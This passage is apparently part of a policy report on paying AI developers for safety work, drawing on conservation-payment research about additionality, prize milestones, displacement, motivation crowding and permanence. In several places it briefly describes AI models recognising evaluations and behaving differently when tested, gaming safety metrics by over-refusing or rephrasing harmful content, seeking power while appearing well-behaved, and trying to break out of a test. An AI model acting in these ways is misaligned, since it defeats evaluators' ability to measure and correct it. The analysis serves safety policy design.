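About five of the eight repairs would therefore be additional. With so few faults, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 12 to 88 percent, but testers could combine the results of many reviews. They could only use faults that can't hurt anyone in the meantime. Engineers who repair one fault also sometimes repair a hidden one along with it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

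The experiment also leaves out developers that never invite testers in. METR has also examined Anthropic's internal monitoring, in a collaboration that an Anthropic employee initiated. Companies that ask for such tests are probably the most willing to act on the results, and perhaps the most likely to have found the faults themselves.

### Paying for safety milestones

A funder could promise money for a specified result instead of choosing evaluators and projects. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the EU do this for generative AI. The EU would define a series of safety milestones, such as a certain level of factual accuracy. The first developer to reach one would receive a sum fixed in advance, and everyone could then compete for the next. Companies, universities and other institutions could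 take part.

Rehse and colleagues call this "pull" funding because it pays for outcomes, whereas "push" funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work. The EU would owe nothing if nobody succeeded, and developers could use any method. As a precedent, they cite an agreement to buy a pneumococcal vaccine at a guaranteed price once somebody had developed one. Developers would bear the risk of failure, so the prize would have to be large enough to attract them.

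To find out how large the reward needs to be, the EU would ask developers to register and then survey a random selection of them about the smallest reward that would make them try. Because developers have a reason to exaggerate, the survey would also ask what they would pay for a batch of the chips used to train AI. The EU would then offer each developer the chips at the price given by another developer that had named a similar reward. A developer that asked for an inflated reward would probably be matched with one whose expensive plans made chips more valuable to it, and so be offered the chips at too high a price. Rehse and colleagues say that, ideally, it would have to buy them.

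In principle, this survey could detect payments that would add nothing. A developer that expected to reach the milestone anyway needs no reward, so its honest answer would be close to zero. But this works only if the penalty for exaggerating is larger than the gain. A developer will exaggerate if doing so raises its expected prize by €20 million and makes it overpay for chips by €1 million. Only a handful of developers could reach an ambitious milestone, so each would know that its answer might affect the prize. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might also collude, and recommend setting rewards on the high side when in doubt.

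The proposal has no estimate of when developers would reach each milestone without a prize. Suppose the best model gives false answers to 8 percent of a set of questions, this rate has been halving every year, and the EU offers €50 million to the first developer to reach 2 percent. If this trend continues, a developer will reach 2 percent in two years without a prize. If the prize brings that forward by six months, the EU pays about €8.3 million for each month gained. If the leading developer doesn't change its plans, it collects the €50 million without reaching 2 percent any sooner.

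A deadline would help. The trend predicts an error rate of 4 percent after one year, so a prize for reaching 2 percent within that year would go only to somebody who beat the forecast. The EU could still pay for progress that would have happened anyway if the whole field sped up for unrelated reasons, which has happened often enough in AI to be a serious concern. If developers judged the target hopeless and didn't try, the EU would get nothing but also pay nothing.

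Paying only the first developer to reach the target makes the problem worse, because the developer already closest to it is the most likely to win, and those with much less safe models have little chance. The EU could instead pay every developer for improving on its own past record, but this gives each a reason to make that record look bad. Saint-Cyr and colleagues found that PES schemes with an individual baseline for each recipient were 18 points less likely to report an improvement than schemes with a common baseline. They suspect that recipients manipulated their baselines, although the study grouped together several quite different kinds of individual baseline.

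Rehse and colleagues suggest that the EU could require winners to publish their models so that others can use the safety techniques. This condition, which they treat as secondary, might change what developers do more than any other part of such a prize. A company might reach 2 percent without any prize and still keep its method secret, in which case the payment would add the publication. However, a leading developer is unlikely to give away its best model for €50 million, and publishing a capable model has dangers of its own. Requiring winners to publish only the method would be cheaper and probably safer.

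The other risk is that developers aim at the measure instead of at safety, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Rehse and colleagues give the example of a test for forbidden keywords, which a developer could pass by teaching its model to express the same harmful content in other words. A developer could also reduce false answers by making its model refuse every difficult question. Rehse and colleagues would therefore require good general performance as well as safety, and would have many independent people attack each model and check one another's findings.

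For general performance, they recommend public contests such as Chatbot Arena, in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They consider these contests difficult to game. A few months after their proposal appeared, Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which was not the version it released to the public. A prize would need to require that the tested model be the one customers will use.

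The EU would also have to limit the number of attempts, either by charging for entries or by rationing them. A model that falls just short of a milestone might have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer can enter 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Using fresh questions for each attempt would stop developers from training on the test, but a model could still pass by luck.

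Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so factories could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Some AI models can create a similar problem without their developers' help, because they recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" in connection with the company's fixed tests. OpenAI supplements those tests by monitoring models in training and use and by having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

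A milestone contract could copy the engineers' surprise visits. The EU could pay half the prize when a model passes and the other half six months later, if a different team gets a similar result. That team would test the model in ordinary use, with new questions and without warning the developer. This would work well for factual accuracy, where the testers know the right answers, but much less well for milestones such as honesty about a model's own intentions, because nobody yet has a reliable second measurement to compare with the first.

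## Effects elsewhere, on motivation and after the money stops

A developer can honestly run every test a funder pays for without changing the overall risk much. The developer might move the testers from other safety work, its engineers might become less willing to do such work unpaid, or the testing might end with the grant. Economists have studied all three problems in conservation programmes. Nobody has measured them for payments to AI developers, so conclusions about AI are inferences.

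### Harm that moves somewhere else

Displacement means that a harm moves from land under contract to land outside it. The longest dispute about its size concerns the US Conservation Reserve Program's cropland contracts. Wu (2000) estimated that for every 100 acres enrolled in the central United States, farmers began cropping 20 acres they had not cropped before. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, reworked the data and found no convincing evidence of displacement. Farmers decide what to enrol and what to plough in the same years, so a region with a lot of marginal land could have high enrolment and a lot of new cropping without one causing the other.

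Fleming (2010), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing enrolment in 1990 with satellite maps of land converted to farming between 1992 and 2001. Across 1,053 counties, displacement was about 4 acres per 100 enrolled, or 3 after allowing for the influence of neighbouring counties. Most of it was on grassland, which is cheap to plough.

Fleming describes several causes of displacement. When land leaves production, crop prices rise, which makes farming elsewhere more profitable. A tractor that is needed less on one farm can be used on a neighbour's. Some owners may also plough land so that it will qualify for the programme later. Because crop prices rise in every county at once, comparing counties cannot detect their effect, so the 4 percent estimate probably leaves out some displacement.

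Displacement matters more when less of the enrolled land is additional. Hellerstein, in *USDA Land Retirement Programs*, cites an estimate that only 8 percent of enrolled acres would have left production anyway. Enrolling 100 acres would then add 92, and displacement of 20 acres would leave a net gain of 72. But Aspelund and Russo found that only about a quarter of contracts near the cut-off were additional. At that rate, the same displacement would reduce a gain of 25 acres to 5. This is a worst case, because land that would have lain idle anyway shouldn't displace any farming. The figures also come from different periods.

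Displacement can be larger when many suppliers sell the same product. *Measuring leakage from carbon projects in open economies* (2004) modelled a project that stopped logging in part of Bolivia. It estimated displacement at 5 to 42 percent, or 2 to 38 percent when later carbon savings counted for less. Much of the range came from assumptions about how far buyers would cut back when the price of wood rose, since other loggers would supply what buyers still wanted. When the US government restricted logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, the yearly harvest there fell by about 2.1 billion board feet, and harvests elsewhere in North America rose by about 1.7 billion.

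In the Ugandan trial, by contrast, Jayachandran and colleagues found no evidence that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, a study of forest-carbon projects, found no general increase in clearing within 10 kilometres of them. But Ugandan owners often sell trees to dealers who supply a national market. If the dealers bought replacement wood from another district, images of nearby land would not show the cutting there.

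| Case | Displacement found | Does the estimate include effects through prices? |
|---|---|---|
| US Conservation Reserve Program | None to 20 acres per 100 enrolled | No |
| Bolivian logging project | 2 to 42% of the carbon saved | Yes, in a model |
| Pacific Northwest logging limits | About 80% of the timber | Yes |
| Ugandan trial | None found nearby | No |
| Forest-carbon projects | No general increase within 10 km | No |

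The low estimates come from studies of nearby land, and the high ones from studies that followed the product through its market. Displacement can also be negative. *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* (2025) found that some forestry projects would also reduce emissions outside their boundaries.

### Staff, spending and rivals

In AI, displacement could begin inside the company that receives the money. *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program* found that enrolling only part of a farm led the average farmer to convert 25 percent of the farm's uncropped land to crops. A developer could do something similar with its staff. Suppose five of its testers check whether models help people make weapons, and five check whether agents stay within their limits. If a funder pays for more weapons tests and the developer moves three of the agent testers to that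 work, the funder sees eight weapons testers instead of five, but the company still has ten testers in total. A contract covering all of its safety staff would prevent this, as the whole-forest contract in Mexico did for land.

If the grant pays for tests the developer had already budgeted for, it also frees money for building more capable models. A $2 million grant is too small to speed up a large developer much, but a change in the developer's behaviour could matter more. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats an old argument that seatbelts can lead people to drive more dangerously, because people who are better protected take more risks until they are back at the level of risk they accept. Similarly, if better monitoring halves the chance that an agent causes harm on each task, and the developer then gives its agents twice as many tasks, customers get twice as much work done but the expected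 number of harmful incidents stays the same.

Bolivia's Noel Kempff Mercado project used a contract to try to prevent displacement. The government compensated logging companies for giving up their rights on public land. According to the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, the companies signed a legally binding agreement not to invest the money in logging elsewhere. Monitors were to track both how the companies spent the money and how much they logged on their other land. A contract with an AI developer could similarly forbid it to spend a safety grant on faster development, but the funder would learn little from checking the grant's accounts, because the company could spend the grant on tests and its own money on chips. The funder would also need to see the company's total safety staffing and release plans, just as Bolivia's monitors needed to see how much the companies logged elsewhere.

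Rival developers outside the contract are like loggers in forests the payments don't cover. If a funder pays one developer to hold back a model for three months of testing, customers may switch to a rival's less thoroughly tested model. Testing that doesn't delay the release avoids this problem. If the developer publishes a better safety method and rivals adopt it, displacement is negative, meaning that the payment reduces risk at other developers.

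A developer might also do less safety work if it expected a funder to pay its customers to do more. This is an analogy from a theoretical model of regulation, not payments, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The model includes companies that create general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance.

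### When payment weakens the wish to do right

Payment may also change how much people want to do the work, an effect economists call motivation crowding. Pattanayak, Wunder and Ferraro raised this worry in their 2010 review. For example, an owner who could earn $50 a year by clearing a hectare of the family's forest might leave it alone because they value it at $60 a year. If an agency then pays $20 a year to protect it, the owner may come to think of conservation as a job and value the forest itself at only $25. Keeping the trees is now worth $45, less than clearing them, so the owner clears a forest that would have survived without the payment.

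The evidence since then is mostly reassuring. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled 16 experiments in which 2,894 users of natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. In such experiments, farmers or other land users typically play a game for small sums, and researchers then add or remove a payment for conserving. On average, people conserved more while they were paid, and after the payments ended they conserved no less than they had before the payments began.

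Monash University's summary of the work, *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, adds that payments had the largest effect on people who had conserved little at first. That is encouraging for additionality, though people who already conserve almost everything have little room to improve. The summary also warns that many of the experiments were short and took place in controlled settings. Such experiments might miss a change in attitude that takes years.

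The Ugandan programme provides a longer test. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) used satellite images from about three years after the last payment. Villages that had been offered payments lost trees slightly more slowly than the others after the payments ended. They should have lost them faster if payment had destroyed people's willingness to conserve. As far as the data could show, owners who had believed at the start that deforestation harmed their community responded no differently from the rest. But most owners were already cutting trees before the programme, so there may have been little voluntary restraint for payments to weaken.

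Villagers' choices are weak evidence about how companies behave. A farmer can decide alone to protect a wood out of duty, but managers at a large AI developer have to justify spending to investors, lawyers and one another. The experiments may be better evidence about how the developer's employees behave. An engineer who used to stay late to investigate odd behaviour in a model might stop once a funder pays a separate team to do it. Or the funding might persuade the engineer that the company finally takes the problem seriously.

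Companies also have a financial reason to withhold unpaid work. A developer that has been paid for one audit may refuse to commission the next until somebody offers to pay. To detect either effect, a funder could record which safety tasks a developer does unpaid before the grant and check whether it still does them a year after the grant ends.

### What lasts after the last payment

Uganda's payments roughly halved tree loss while they lasted. After they ended, tree cover fell by 7.4 percent a year in villages that had received the offer and by 8.3 percent in the others. By December 2016, the villages offered payment had lost 37.4 percent of their original tree cover and the others 46.6 percent. Owners had resumed clearing, but not fast enough to catch up with the other villages. Kemigisha, Babweteera and colleagues (2023), in *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*,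 surveyed 268 former participants and non-participants and reached a similar conclusion. They call it "weak permanence", because owners stopped conserving trees but the earlier gain in forest remained.

The return to clearing is also evidence that the payments had protected forest that owners would otherwise have cleared. The World Bank points out that if owners had kept protecting their forest after the payments stopped, they might never have needed the money to do so.

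Farmers in Quindío, Colombia, behaved differently. From 2003 to 2007 a project paid them to add trees and shrubs to their cattle pastures, and paid more for changes that stored more carbon or sheltered more wildlife. Pagiola, Honey-Rosés and Freire-González returned four years after the last payment for *Evaluation of the Permanence of Land Use Change Induced by Payments* (2016).

| Paid farms in Quindío | 2003 | 2007 | 2011 |
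|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pasture without trees | 24.8% of land | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Improved pasture with many trees | 0.1% of land | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Fences and windbreaks of living trees | 2 km | 357 km | 386 km |

In 2011, unpaid farms nearby still had almost no densely wooded pasture and only 17 kilometres of living fences. In Nicaragua, where the same project ran, the World Bank's *Do changes in land use caused by Payments for Environmental Services last?* reports that only one of 72 farmers had significantly cut back on the new practices after four years. Only one had expanded them, which suggests few would have paid for the planting themselves.

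The new pastures earned farmers a return of 4 to 14 percent in the project's estimates, but planting was expensive and the benefits took years to arrive. Two conditions explain why a temporary payment could have a lasting effect:

*A farmer adopts the practice unpaid if: yearly gain × years it lasts > set-up cost*

*A farmer keeps it after the payments end if: yearly gain > 0*

A temporary payment has a lasting effect only if the practice is profitable once the payment stops. Suppose planting trees costs $500 and adds $40 a year to a farmer's income for ten years. The farmer won't spend $500 to gain $400, but if a programme pays $150 of the cost, planting becomes worthwhile. Once the trees are growing, the farmer gains $40 a year by keeping them. But if a landowner could earn $60 a year more from pasture than from forest, keeping the trees means losing that income every year, so protection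 ends when the payments do.

Building something durable does not ensure that it will last. Stefano Pagiola, who wrote the World Bank article, visited a celebrated soil conservation project in El Salvador a few years after it had built many kilometres of terraces, and he could not find any of them.

Sometimes a payment makes the old practice more attractive once the payment ends. Jacobson (2013) found in *Temporal Spillovers in Land Conservation* that some land leaving the Conservation Reserve Program was 22 to 27 percent more likely to be farmed than comparable land that had never enrolled. Years without crops improve the soil, and federal rules made it easier to claim farm subsidies on former programme land than on land its owner had left idle without payment.

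Where a practice never pays for itself, the funder has to keep paying. *Sustained participation in a Payments for Ecosystem Services program reduces deforestation* (Charoud, Costedoat and colleagues, 2023) found that continued participation reduced forest clearing in a Mexican farming frontier. But funding for Mexico's national programme fell from more than $50 million in 2016 to less than $16 million in 2017, and the area it enrolled or renewed fell from almost 600,000 hectares to less than 170,000.

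For AI, the rule favours paying for reusable testing tools. Suppose a tool costs $3 million to build and then saves a developer $200,000 a year, after running costs, for five years. The developer wouldn't build it for a total saving of $1 million, but would keep using it if a funder had paid for it. Unlike trees, test tools lose value as they age, because new models behave differently and may have been trained on the test questions. Some tools could also have the same drawback as the rested farmland, since a developer can use a hard set of test problems to make its models more capable.

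A recurring audit is more like forest protection. If it costs $2 million a year and the customer trust it earns is worth only $500,000 to the developer, the developer will stop the audits when the funder stops paying. Earlier audits may leave useful repairs and access agreements, but an audit of a model that is no longer used protects few people. A funder could plan to pay until a law, an insurer or large customers require the audits. These judgements about tools and audits are inferences from the incentives, since nobody has followed AI developers after safety grants ended.

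### Whether preventing small failures weakens the pressure for rules

Some people in AI safety also argue that preventing small accidents may weaken the pressure for stronger measures. If so, caution would decline until accidents became common enough to alarm people again, and even safety work that would not have happened without payment might achieve little in the long run.

A stronger version is that preventing early failures does harm. *AI Safety* (2024) compares an increasingly powerful AI system to a climber who is given chalk. The chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. If a safety measure is certain to postpone a system's first failure until the system is more powerful, and failures get worse as power grows, the measure does more harm than good.

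That conclusion holds only if the measure does nothing but postpone failure. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a later one does 10. If the measure also gives a 95 percent chance of avoiding the later failure, the expected damage is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 units, which is less than the early failure would do. The measure is worth having here if that chance is above 90 percent, but nobody knows the real probabilities for AI.

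Visible failures can be expensive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But companies can foresee such losses, and fear of them may make a developer careful before it has an accident. The paper's greater concern is AI systems that behave well enough to attract users while seeking power in unintended ways. A grant that removes only the visible signs of a fault could help produce such a system. This risk is a good reason to avoid superficial fixes, but a much weaker reason to leave faults unfixed.

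The White House Accord fits the argument, but one voluntary agreement isn't enough evidence that governments respond reliably to accidents. Accidents also hurt people. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI safety should concentrate on harms happening now, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Allowing those harms to continue as a warning would leave the victims to suffer, and legislators might ignore the warning anyway.

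People who make this argument mainly want funders to move money to political advocacy and to research that companies have little reason to pay for, and few want developers to ignore known faults. They accept that strong internal controls become essential once AI systems are capable of taking over, and that nobody knows when that will be. Small failures might also lead companies to prevent the larger ones that would have prompted governments to act.

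A funder can also prevent harm without hiding the danger if it requires developers to publish the results of paid tests, including failures they caught in time. Reading that a model tried to break out of a test could alert legislators to the danger before the model attacks anyone's computers, though it would probably alarm them less than a real attack.
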